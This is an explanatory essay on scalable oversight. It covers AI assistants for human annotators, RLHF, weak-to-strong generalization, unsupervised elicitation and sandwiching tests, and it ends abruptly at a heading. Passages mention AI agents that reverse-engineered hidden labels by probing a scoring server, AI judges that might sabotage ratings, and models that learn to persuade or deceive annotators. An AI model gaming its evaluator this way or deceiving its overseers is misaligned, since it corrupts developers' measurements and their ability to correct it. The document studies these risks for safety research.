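# Scalable Oversight with AI Assistance for Annotators Who Cannot Find the Right Answer

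## When an annotator cannot tell which answer is right

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems when the supervisors cannot reliably judge the work unaided. Developers train and test language models partly on human judgements. They pay people, called annotators (also raters or labellers), to read a model's output and mark which of two answers is better, or whether a sentence is true. This works on easy tasks, but on harder ones the annotator often cannot tell. One response is to give annotators an AI system that helps them but leaves the judgement to them.

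Suppose an annotator has to compare two six-hundred-line programs, written for a customer who wants to merge two client databases and remove duplicates. Both programs work on the sample file and come with a clear explanation, but one treats any two clients with the same name and birthday as one person and deletes the second record. A database engineer with a free afternoon would probably find the fault. The annotator has twenty minutes and a little programming experience. They see nothing wrong in either program and pick the one with the clearer comments, and the record doesn't show that the choice was a guess.

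### What developers do with the judgements

One destination for that choice is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model under training, called the supervised model, writes two responses to the same request, and an annotator marks the better one. From many such comparisons the developer fits a reward model, which takes a request $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a score $r(x, y)$ for how good people would find the response. The developer then adjusts the supervised model $P_\theta$ to score well:

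$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{sft}}\right)$$

The second term penalizes drift from $P_{\mathrm{sft}}$, the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

The procedure tacitly assumes that annotators' preferences are perfect data, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*. Random mistakes do limited harm, but a consistent one becomes part of what the model is trained to do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of annotators who are tired or cannot follow the content, and who may fall back on preferring the longer response. The reward model learns this correlation, and the supervised model then learns to write longer responses, just as it would learn to write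 clear comments in the database case.

Developers also use human judgements to evaluate finished models and to monitor models in use for harmful actions. Google DeepMind (2025) wants AI monitors to reject actions they are unsure about or flag them for further review. A human reviewer would face the same problem as the annotator, possibly with less time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision scales badly when an AI agent acts faster than a person can review its work, or works outside the reviewer's expertise.

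### Four reasons for failure

An assistant (the AI system that helps the annotator, which may be the supervised model itself) helps more with one of those two conditions than the other. It is useful to distinguish four reasons why an annotator fails.

AI assistance is most promising when the annotator lacks only time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted. A second AI system trained to find flaws could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether they are flawed.

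Sometimes the annotator lacks information, such as a source document, a log, or the result of running the program on a larger file. An assistant can often fetch it, but some information does not exist yet. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects appear long after the judgement is due. Other information is inside the supervised model in a form that nobody can put into words, for instance when an answer rests on statistical patterns across a huge dataset.

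Missing expertise is harder to make up for. Leike and colleagues list machine code and folded proteins among the things that people cannot evaluate directly. An assistant can sometimes turn an expert's question into one a layperson can answer, such as "These four lines delete the second of two clients who share a name and birthday; did the customer want that?" The annotator then has to trust the description of the four lines or be able to check it, and a false description may sound just as plausible. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper and colleagues (2023) class errors from limited time, attention or care as tractable, but they class as fundamental the problem that people can judge hard examples badly even with perfect information and extended time. The case for assistance rests partly on the second class being smaller than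 it looks, because a good explanation can make a hard example easier to judge.

Some questions have no settled answer. Annotators and experts alike may disagree about a moral dilemma, or about whether a reply to a grieving user was tactful. An assistant can lay out consequences or show an annotator that two of her answers conflict, but it cannot supply a correct label if there is none.

In this last case, experimenters also cannot measure whether assistance works, because they lack a reference answer. This is the answer they treat as correct, usually because experts gave it or because it follows from information hidden from the annotator. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Human-AI Complementarity* that moral reasoning may already be a domain without a good way to collect reference answers. They expect the problem to spread to other domains as AI systems become hard to tell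 apart from experts.

### Checking an answer and producing one

Human judgement of AI output can scale only if checking an answer is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume this is true of many tasks, rather than all. If the assumption holds, a person can train a system to do things they could not do themselves.

Complexity theory offers some support for the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. For example, known methods for finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can need exponential time in the worst case, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it and counting the points. Problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly form the class NP, problems it can solve quickly form the class P, and most researchers believe that the two classes differ.

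The assumption that an answer is easier to check than to produce fails for yes-or-no questions, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge. If a model answers "yes" to "is this program free of security holes?", an annotator can check that only by answering the question from scratch. They suggest also asking the model for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to write. This seems right for "no, the hole is on line 212" but much less so for "yes", where the explanation has to cover the whole program. Complexity theory has the same asymmetry. Showing a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once proves that such a trip exists, but nobody knows a short proof that works in general for networks without one. So an assistant is in a better position to show an annotator that an answer is wrong than that it is right.

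An annotator also differs from the verifier in the definition of NP, which never errs. Annotators can be persuaded to accept wrong answers, and training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. Some outputs are also too hard for a person to evaluate, much as some problems lie outside NP. Researchers then apply the same premise to critiques. An annotator who could not find the fault in a program may be able to check a critique, which is a written statement of where the fault lies. If the critique is also too hard to check, the annotator needs help with that too, and how far this can go is an open question.

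### Trusting the assistant too much or too little

An annotator with an AI assistant can go wrong in two new ways. They can over-rely on it, accepting its view when it is wrong and they would have done better alone, or under-rely on it, rejecting or ignoring its view when it is right.

Under-reliance and over-reliance need different measurements. Jain and colleagues, who studied people checking AI-written sentences for factual accuracy, measured under-reliance by how often annotators were still wrong when the assistant had the right label. For over-reliance, they needed a comparison group of annotators working alone. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 100 items, and annotators get 60 of them right alone but only 50 when they see the assistant's verdict. They would have missed 40 items anyway, so only the net loss of 10 is evidence of over-reliance. Jain and colleagues admit that the measure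 is a little crude, because it sorts items by whether the assistant's final label was correct, and an assistant with a wrong label may still have shown useful evidence.

Average accuracy can hide over-reliance. An annotator who copies a good assistant will score far higher than one working alone, but will add nothing to what the assistant provided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns of this outcome when an interface "spoon-feeds" people an answer with a persuasive explanation. Over-reliance can also occur without an official assistant. Casper and colleagues observe that people doing paid knowledge work increasingly hand it to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of asking a human.

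### From "scalable" to "amplified"

The phrase "scalable oversight" has changed in meaning since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described it. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns from visible dirt alone can do well by pushing the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested revealing the true reward on a small fraction of episodes and having the robot learn which of the easier signals predict it. The user in this example can judge the office perfectly well but doesn't have time to inspect it after every episode.

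Three proposals from 2018 addressed tasks that people cannot judge unaided:

- In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them.
- In iterated amplification, a person assembles the answer to a hard question from AI answers to easier ones.
- In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues put forward, each trained system helps the user evaluate the next, more capable one.

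Leike and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every training signal takes too long, so helper systems summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing the novel, and the user can train the helpers with ordinary human feedback. Leike and colleagues left open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from one stage to the next.

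By 2022, the definition of scalable oversight had shifted to the newer problem. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. They tested it with sandwiching, which uses tasks where specialists succeed but the model and unaided non-specialists both fail. The older sense remained in use. A survey called *AI Alignment* (2023) traces scalable oversight to two difficulties, the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate.

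Google DeepMind changed the name to "amplified oversight" because "scalable" may suggest stretching supervision over large numbers of situations, which its aim does not necessarily include. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes amplified oversight as supervision of any single situation that comes as close as possible to that of a human who completely understands why the AI system produced its output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that this ideal human would also have unlimited ability to reflect. No real annotator meets that standard, so it serves as a goal to work toward. This goal separates the field from weak-to-strong generalization, which leaves the flawed labels as they are in the hope that the stronger model will learn to do better than they do.

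The work is still mostly research. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that most of their amplified-oversight team's effort goes into unpublished experiments on debate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, though companies do not document everything they do and some may use them without saying so. The same paper reports no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, a problem that DeepMind's term "amplified oversight" does not cover.

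### Why keep people at all

Jain and colleagues had a practical reason to ask this question, because their AI fact-checker was more accurate overall than a typical annotator. They argue for keeping people partly because people and AI systems make different mistakes. Annotators beat the fact-checker on the items where it was least confident, and a supervised model that has learned to exploit the weaknesses of AI judges may still fail to fool a person. This is an empirical claim that could stop being true as AI judges improve.

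They also distrust AI judges, because a sufficiently capable system might sabotage its ratings. People do this too, but institutions have long experience guarding against dishonest people and very little guarding against dishonest AI systems. The same worry applies to AI assistants, especially when the assistant is the model being supervised, and an annotator who defers to the assistant offers no protection.

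The remaining reason to rely on human judgment is that humans have authority over values. Jain and colleagues argue that humans are more accurate by definition on questions about human preferences. In a forum discussion of a blog post on the same work by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, a commenter named Charlie objected that this fails on hard problems because human answers are not always "direct access to some underlying truth". People answer differently in different contexts, and someone asked to reflect on her own answer may reject it, perhaps even in favour of an AI system's.

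In reply, Bridgers and colleagues dropped the word "accuracy" and restated their claim as saying that humans are the source of information about human values, however hard that information is to elicit. They suggested eliciting it more carefully, using experts from varied backgrounds, deliberation, and AI assistance that counters known biases. Charlie thought this would fail as a main strategy because people are not that consistent even in neutral settings, and a single scale of accuracy fits badly with conclusions that change with what a person has read or how an argument is framed. He also argued that a committee reviewing an AI system's proposal is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict the committee's verdict, and if the prediction was accurate, the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without consulting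 people.

That reply seems sound, but it supports less than the original claim. It justifies occasionally testing the AI's predictions against people's judgments, but not having people judge individual outputs. The tests would also be subject to the inconsistency that Charlie described. These problems matter for questions of value but not for the database example, where the program either deletes the second client or does not. When an assistant changes an annotator's answer to a question of value, it may have helped her think or may have steered her, and there is no reference answer to show which.

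## Improving the annotator's judgement versus learning from weak labels

The annotator who cannot tell the two database programs apart will still submit a label. The developer can improve that label, for example by giving the annotator an assistant that points to the four lines that delete the second client. Or the developer can train on thousands of such labels as they are and hope that the supervised model learns what the annotators meant to reward. This second approach is called weak supervision, which means training on labels that the developer knows are noisy, partial or made by a less capable labeller, without first improving them.

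A model that can write a program to merge two databases has probably learned something about whether such a program does what the customer asked. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) argues that a supervisor of such a model doesn't need to teach it anything new. The labels only have to draw out what the model has already learned, and flawed labels might be enough for that.

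### How a student can outperform its supervisor

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know what happens when people supervise a model much smarter than they are. They could not test this directly, so they put a small language model in the person's place and followed three steps:

1. They trained a small model on reference answers for some task and had it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
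2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on reference answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task.

The student usually lands somewhere between the supervisor and the ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far up it gets:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

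If the supervisor is right on 60% of items, the student on 72% and the ceiling model on 80%, the PGR is $(72-60)/(80-60) = 0.6$. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score. PGR doesn't measure the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. With the same supervisor and a ceiling of 61%, a student at 60.6% would also score 0.6. In the first example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still be wrong on 20% of items.

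The 2023 results depended heavily on the task. On 22 standard language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but could recover over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. The task most like an annotator's work was predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer. On that task, the students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

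They also found ways to do better, though none worked in every setting. One was to add a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Another was to train a series of models of intermediate size, each labelling data for the next, which helped on chess but not on the ChatGPT preferences.

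In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, using a half-billion-parameter model to supervise a four-billion-parameter one. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on judging maths solutions and 0.47 on judging code, neither of which they had used to develop it. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code.

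When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the same work, Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they extracted the base model's preferences too crudely, by asking only for a single letter, A or B. Anthropic's summary calls the method they tried the agents' most effective, but the technical report describes one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. So 0.97 is an impressive result for one pair of small models, but there is little evidence yet that it carries over to large ones.

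### Asking people for less

Weak-to-strong generalization uses people's labels for every hard item, even though many will be wrong, while easy-to-hard generalization uses only reliable labels for easy items. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the second approach on competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained an evaluator to judge solutions to problems of levels 1 to 3, step by step, and used it to score attempted solutions at every level. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than finding one, so an evaluator might carry over to harder problems better than a solver does. A model with 34 billion parameters got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right when the evaluator's scores were used to choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem.

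Later results are mixed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the items in six datasets by how well thousands of language models did on them, without using human opinions of difficulty. Neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent gains across the whole range of difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) is more encouraging. After training on problems about small graphs, models improved on larger ones under every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning. The two findings may be compatible, because a larger graph needs more steps of the same procedure, whereas an item that most models fail may need something different. An annotator's hard items probably include both kinds.

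With AI-written feedback, an AI system rather than an annotator compares the responses. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version, people write a list of principles and a model judges responses against them. People's earlier judgements of responses still matter because, as Burns and colleagues point out, Constitutional AI includes an initial round of ordinary RLHF. The AI system's feedback may well be more accurate than an annotator's, as Jain and colleagues found with their fact-checker. But it replaces the annotator's judgement, whereas an assistant would inform that judgement.

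Unsupervised elicitation goes furthest and uses no labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a whole dataset in the way that makes the labels fit together best. For a set $D$ of examples and labels, their method looks for a high score on

$$U(D) = \alpha \, \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The count of contradictions is there because labelling everything "true" would make each label very easy to predict. The search starts from a handful of random labels, adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.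 People contribute the wording of the question and a simple rule, such as that two different answers to a problem cannot both be right.

On grade-school maths and common misconceptions, the unsupervised method worked as well as training on reference answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also tested it on a task people are bad at, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators got 60% right, while the unsupervised method got 80%, the same as training on reference answers. They then trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison shows only that one AI judge rated them about equally.

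*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for why such a method can work. A dataset can be labelled in many ways, so the method needs a basis for choosing among them. Picking the labels that are jointly most probable under the pretrained model amounts to picking the simplest explanation by that model's standards. The paper argues that no better standard is available in practice, because the model is trained on the largest sample of text anyone has. This is plausible, but labels chosen by the best available standard can still be false, because a misconception that runs through much of the text would also produce a coherent set of labels.

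The method also has to find the concept that the developer had in mind. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a case where it could not. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The model did no better than chance. Nobody could have guessed that rule, but a model can also settle on the wrong concept when the question is clear.

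In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to provoke this. In one, each maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. In another, the prompt asked whether public statements were factually correct, and nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. On a mix of maths problems and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no right answer, as about the maths.

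The opposite happened on one task, picking out malicious computer commands, where the training examples were all, or almost all, harmless, as they would be in practice. The methods that learned from those examples did poorly. An easy-to-hard method that had learned only from simple statements about which number is larger did well with a 70-billion-parameter model, but not with an 8-billion one. Canavan and colleagues also combined easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods, which only partly helped. They did not test weak-to-strong generalization or any method that fine-tunes the model, so the strongest results above have not been tested under these conditions.

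### What these methods leave undone

Learning from weak labels does not help an annotator who has twenty minutes to compare two programs. Even if weak-to-strong training goes well and the student prefers the program that keeps both clients, the annotator has a model's verdict but no better way to check it than before. That may be fine if the developer only wants a better model, but a person who has to approve an agent's action before it runs still needs help judging that action.

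Weak labels can also teach the student the supervisor's systematic errors, such as a preference for clear comments. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when a student learned ChatGPT preferences from a much weaker supervisor. The student often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data, because it had begun to fit the supervisor's errors. They note that a student with unlimited data would eventually copy its supervisor perfectly, for a PGR of 0.

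More hopefully, Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. But the supervisor was a small language model, whose mistakes may be hard for a large model to imitate. Human mistakes may be much easier to imitate, since a model trained on human writing has had many chances to learn them. They list this among the ways their experiment differs from the real problem.

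It is also hard to know whether any of this has worked. PGR requires reference answers both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. Anthropic's agents relied on them even more, because they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the hidden labels and returned a PGR. Some agents worked out the true labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but honest agents also used the score to decide which ideas to keep, and a task without reference answers has no such score. Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method for catching AI systems that break the law unnoticed could be inadequate for a long time before anyone found out.

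A developer who gives annotators an assistant also needs reference answers, to find out whether they judge better with it. The developer can get these by testing on questions that experts can answer (sandwiching) or by hiding information from the annotator. Assistance does have one modest advantage after testing, which is that the annotator can look at the evidence on a particular item, for example by running the program on two clients who share a name and birthday. This doesn't help when the annotator can't assess the evidence.

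Assistance and weak supervision therefore differ in scope, and this difference is not an argument against weak supervision. Researchers who work on weak supervision make the same distinction. Burns and colleagues contrast their aim of generalizing beyond human supervision with improving that supervision, and Sun and colleagues write that their setting "differs from enhancing human oversight".

### The ceiling on human judgement

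One argument for putting the effort into weak supervision instead is that AI systems are getting better at writing programs, while people are not getting much better at judging them. An assistant helps a person judge harder work, but Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, call it overly optimistic to assume that a person with an assistant can always stay ahead of the systems they supervise. They expect human supervision to eventually become insignificant even with strong assistants, and they propose using the strongest model that people have managed to align as the supervisor instead. Unsupervised elicitation may also work better with stronger models. On questions about common misconceptions, Wen, Ankner and colleagues' method fell somewhat short of training on reference answers with an 8-billion-parameter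 model but about matched it with a 70-billion-parameter one.

This argument is hard to dismiss, but nobody knows where the ceiling is, and it may be high for tasks where a short piece of evidence is enough to decide the answer. The argument is also no reason to stop helping annotators who are below the ceiling. For that stage, Sang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that assistants help the supervisor produce better labels and a stronger student then learns from those labels and, with luck, surpasses them.

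How much a student gains from better labels is less clear. Sang and colleagues tested this on school science questions, using the pooled votes of several small models as the supervisor. Pooling seven medium-sized models raised the supervisor's accuracy from 69.4% to 71.4%, and the largest student's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 73.8%. Pooling seventeen of the smallest models raised the supervisor's accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%, but the largest student stayed at 68.2%. On a test of 2,000 items, a change of less than a point could easily be due to chance. The supervisors were also groups of models, so the results may not apply to a person with an assistant.

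The weak-to-strong setup can at least compare the two approaches directly, as Burns and colleagues point out. Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison. One of their four hand-tuned methods trained the strong model to write critiques that helped the weak model judge. Here the annotator was a half-billion-parameter model. The best of the four methods scored 0.23 on the chat data, so this one scored no higher. A model that small may not be able to use a critique, which makes the result weak evidence about human annotators.

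### When an expert can only say "not this option"

Instead of improving a label or accepting a poor one, we can ask the annotator for a less informative label that they can give reliably. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a difficult case may still be sure that the heart is not the problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such labels.

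A developer has multiple-choice questions with $K$ options and one expert for each option. For every question, the developer picks one of the experts at random and asks only whether the answer is that expert's option. A "yes" gives an ordinary correct label, while a "no" gives only a rejected option. For the questions that got a "no", the developer records the rate $r$ at which the model had picked the rejected option. The model's accuracy $A$ is unknown.

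The model is wrong on a share $1 - A$ of the questions. Each question has $K - 1$ wrong options, and because the developer chose the expert at random, the rejected option is equally likely to be any of them. A wrong answer from the model therefore matches the rejected option one time in $K - 1$:

$$r = \frac{1 - A}{K - 1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = 1 - (K - 1)\, r$$

If there are four options and a model picks the rejected one 10% of the time, its estimated accuracy is $1 - 3 \times 0.1 = 70\%$. A model that guesses at random would pick the rejected option 25% of the time, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 25%.

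The formula works only if the expert is chosen at random. Suppose a hospital always asks the cardiologist, and the model never names the heart as the cause when the heart is fine. Then $r$ is zero and the formula gives perfect accuracy, no matter how often the model confuses the other three options.

Rejections also carry less information than correct labels, so the developer needs more of them. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of one ordinary label takes $1 + (K - 2)/A$ rejections, where $K$ is the number of options and $A$ is the model's accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, this is just under four. They also tried the method on classifying Japanese company reports into 16 industries, where the model was right only about a fifth of the time. The formula then gives about 70 rejections per ordinary label, and with a few hundred reports the estimates were far too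 noisy to use.

It worked better on medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, where rejections alone gave 68.8% accuracy, compared with 70.4% from ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues also used the rejections as a training signal for software that searches for better ways to combine calls to a language model. The software found setups that beat hand-designed ones on three datasets, although Yin and colleagues reported the better of two scoring methods for each dataset.

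Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from known correct answers instead of collecting them from cardiologists, so their experiments test the arithmetic but not whether specialists reject answers reliably. Moderate errors would not ruin the estimate. If experts wrongly rejected the true answer one time in twenty, the estimate in the example would be about 67% instead of 70%. Errors that experts share with the model would be a bigger problem.

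Partitioned supervision measures how often a model's answers are right without showing which of them are right, so it is better suited to testing a model than to approving individual outputs. It doesn't help when an annotator compares two responses, because rejecting one is the same as choosing the other. The annotator with the two database programs can't tell which one to reject.

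## Testing assistance on questions whose answers are hidden from the annotator

Suppose the developer gives that annotator an assistant, and the annotator switches from the program with the clearer comments to the other one. Nobody can tell whether the new label is better unless somebody knows which program is better. Annotators with an assistant may feel surer, work faster and agree with each other more often, but this doesn't show that their labels are more accurate, because the same would happen if the assistant confidently told everyone the same wrong thing.

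Researchers test assistance on questions with reference answers, which they hide from the annotators. They hope a method that works on these questions will also work on questions that have no reference answer.

### Sandwiching

The usual design is sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues adapted from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. In its simplest form the test has five steps:

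1. Choose a task that experts do well and that both the model and unaided non-experts do badly, such as finding the faults in database programs.
2. Obtain the experts' answers and lock them away.
3. Recruit people who lack the experts' knowledge, and check that they do badly alone.
4. Give them the assistant and let them judge the items. They may not consult an expert or anything an expert has written.
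5. Score their judgements against the experts' answers.

The original proposal requires more in the fourth step. Bowman and colleagues illustrate it with medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on a great deal of debunked research and amateur opinion. People with no medical training would try to prompt or train the model to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or medical textbooks. They would keep adjusting it until they were convinced that they had succeeded. Clinicians would then compare it with a model that they had supervised themselves. If it fell short, the researchers would change the oversight method and start again. The aim is a method that non-experts can get right on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to tell them that they failed once a model outperforms every expert.

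The ban on textbooks is stricter than the conditions most annotators work under, since they can usually search the web. The test bans textbooks because the experts' knowledge represents knowledge that nobody will have in the real case, so annotators shouldn't be able to look it up.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by leaving the model unchanged, so that people could only talk to it, and by using an existing answer key instead of live experts. This makes a test far cheaper but restricts it to tasks with definite answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) tries the design on a more open task, in which people describe software they want but cannot fully specify it or check the result. The model writes a requirements document, and the test measures how close a non-expert's supervision comes to an expert's.

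### Where the reference answers come from

One source is exam questions written by experts. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry intended for oversight experiments. According to the benchmark catalogue LabIndex, skilled non-experts with unlimited internet access get 34% right and experts with doctorates get 65%, while guessing gives 25%. An assistant could therefore improve the non-experts' accuracy substantially.

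The answer key can be wrong. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that 5–10% of the questions are invalid. Error rates have been higher in other expert-written sets. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and corrected errors in 42% of them. Models' scores rose after the corrections, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. This is somewhat reassuring for studies that only compare two conditions, unless the errors cluster in the hard questions where people need help most.

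Even a few faulty questions become a serious problem once the model is highly accurate. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the best model scores 95.45% on the 198 questions of GPQA's most widely used subset. It therefore disagrees with the answer key on nine questions, while the estimate above implies that ten to twenty are faulty. Most of these disagreements could be errors in the key, and an annotator who overruled the model on those questions would get credit for a wrong answer. The model also scores well above the experts' 65%, so GPQA no longer meets the first condition of sandwiching unless researchers use an older or weaker model.

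Researchers can also create a gap in knowledge by asking about a text that the annotator cannot read, or cannot finish in time. The reading-comprehension questions in QuALITY require understanding a story of about 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but Bowman and colleagues allowed annotators five minutes. Answer keys for such questions are easier to trust because any careful reader can check them. A team of readers with no time limit agrees with QuALITY's key about 94% of the time.

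The weakness of this method is that the annotator in the test may lack something different from what annotators lack in practice. A reader given five minutes with a story lacks time, whereas an annotator judging an unfamiliar program lacks expertise. An assistant can settle many questions about a story by quoting one sentence, which the annotator can then find in the text. A legal argument or a proof often has no such sentence. A good result on QuALITY is therefore better evidence that assistance would help with the contract of several thousand pages than that it would help with the database programs.

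Both kinds of answer key identify the right answer but don't show whether an annotator rejected a bad answer for a good reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collected worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts had marked or described the errors in most of the flawed solutions. These annotations allow separate scores for noticing that a solution is flawed and for naming the flaw. On science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at noticing flaws but clearly worse at naming them. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason. The best model named the actual error in 40% of these arguments, and human experts did so in 26%.

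Experts don't always agree on where a solution goes wrong, so an annotator who finds a real flaw may get no credit because the key marks a different one. Even when OpenAI's o3 model saw the correct and flawed versions of a science solution side by side, it named the same first error as the solution's author only 79% of the time. The experts also excluded ambiguous items, including almost a third of the medical ones, which makes the key more reliable but removes some of the questions on which a real annotator would most need help.

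Many of the flaws are also artificial, as are the bugs that researchers insert in programs to train AI critics. Experts wrote some of the flaws, and models wrote others on request. A model that had learned to get wrong answers past its annotators might make subtler errors, or different ones.

A single expert is also a weak baseline. On the medical solutions, one clinician identified the marked error 34% of the time, compared with 80% for the best model. But several clinicians had worked on the answer key, and a panel of them would probably have done better than one. Before concluding that a model outperforms experts, a researcher should check how many experts it was compared with.

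### What to compare the assisted annotator with

Say that assisted annotators get 75% of the hidden answers right. To know whether that is good, a researcher needs three other scores from the same kind of items:

- the person alone, with the same amount of time and the same other tools, such as web search
- the AI system alone, asked in the best way the researchers can find
- a person who always agrees with the assistant, whatever it tells them during the test

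The last two are the same if the assistant gives its own answer. They differ when the experimenters tell the assistant which answer to defend. In some comparison conditions for debate, they choose the wrong answer half the time, so an annotator who always agrees with the assistant scores 50% however capable the model is. This is useful for studying how people respond to wrong advice, but it is an easy baseline for a new method to beat, because an ordinary assistant argues for its own answer and may be right far more than half the time.

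Overall accuracy should also be split by whether the AI system is right. Let $a$ be the AI system's accuracy, $r$ the annotators' accuracy on the items it gets right, and $w$ their accuracy on the items it gets wrong. Then

$$\text{assisted accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

Someone who always agrees has $r = 1$ and $w = 0$, which gives an accuracy of $a$. The annotators do better than that only if they rescue more wrong items than they spoil right ones:

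$$(1-a)\,w > a\,(1-r)$$

If the AI system is right 75% of the time and the annotators reject a tenth of its right answers, they lose 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. To be more accurate than the system alone, they have to correct more than 30% of its mistakes. This quickly gets harder as the system improves. At 95% accuracy, annotators who reject only one right answer in twenty have to correct more than 95% of its mistakes.

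A method can therefore make people much better at catching errors and still leave them less accurate than the AI system on average. This is probably a failure if the developer wants to produce labels cheaply. But $w$ matters more than the total when the developer wants to catch rare bad outputs from a model that might have learned to deceive, and a test that reports only the total omits $w$.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

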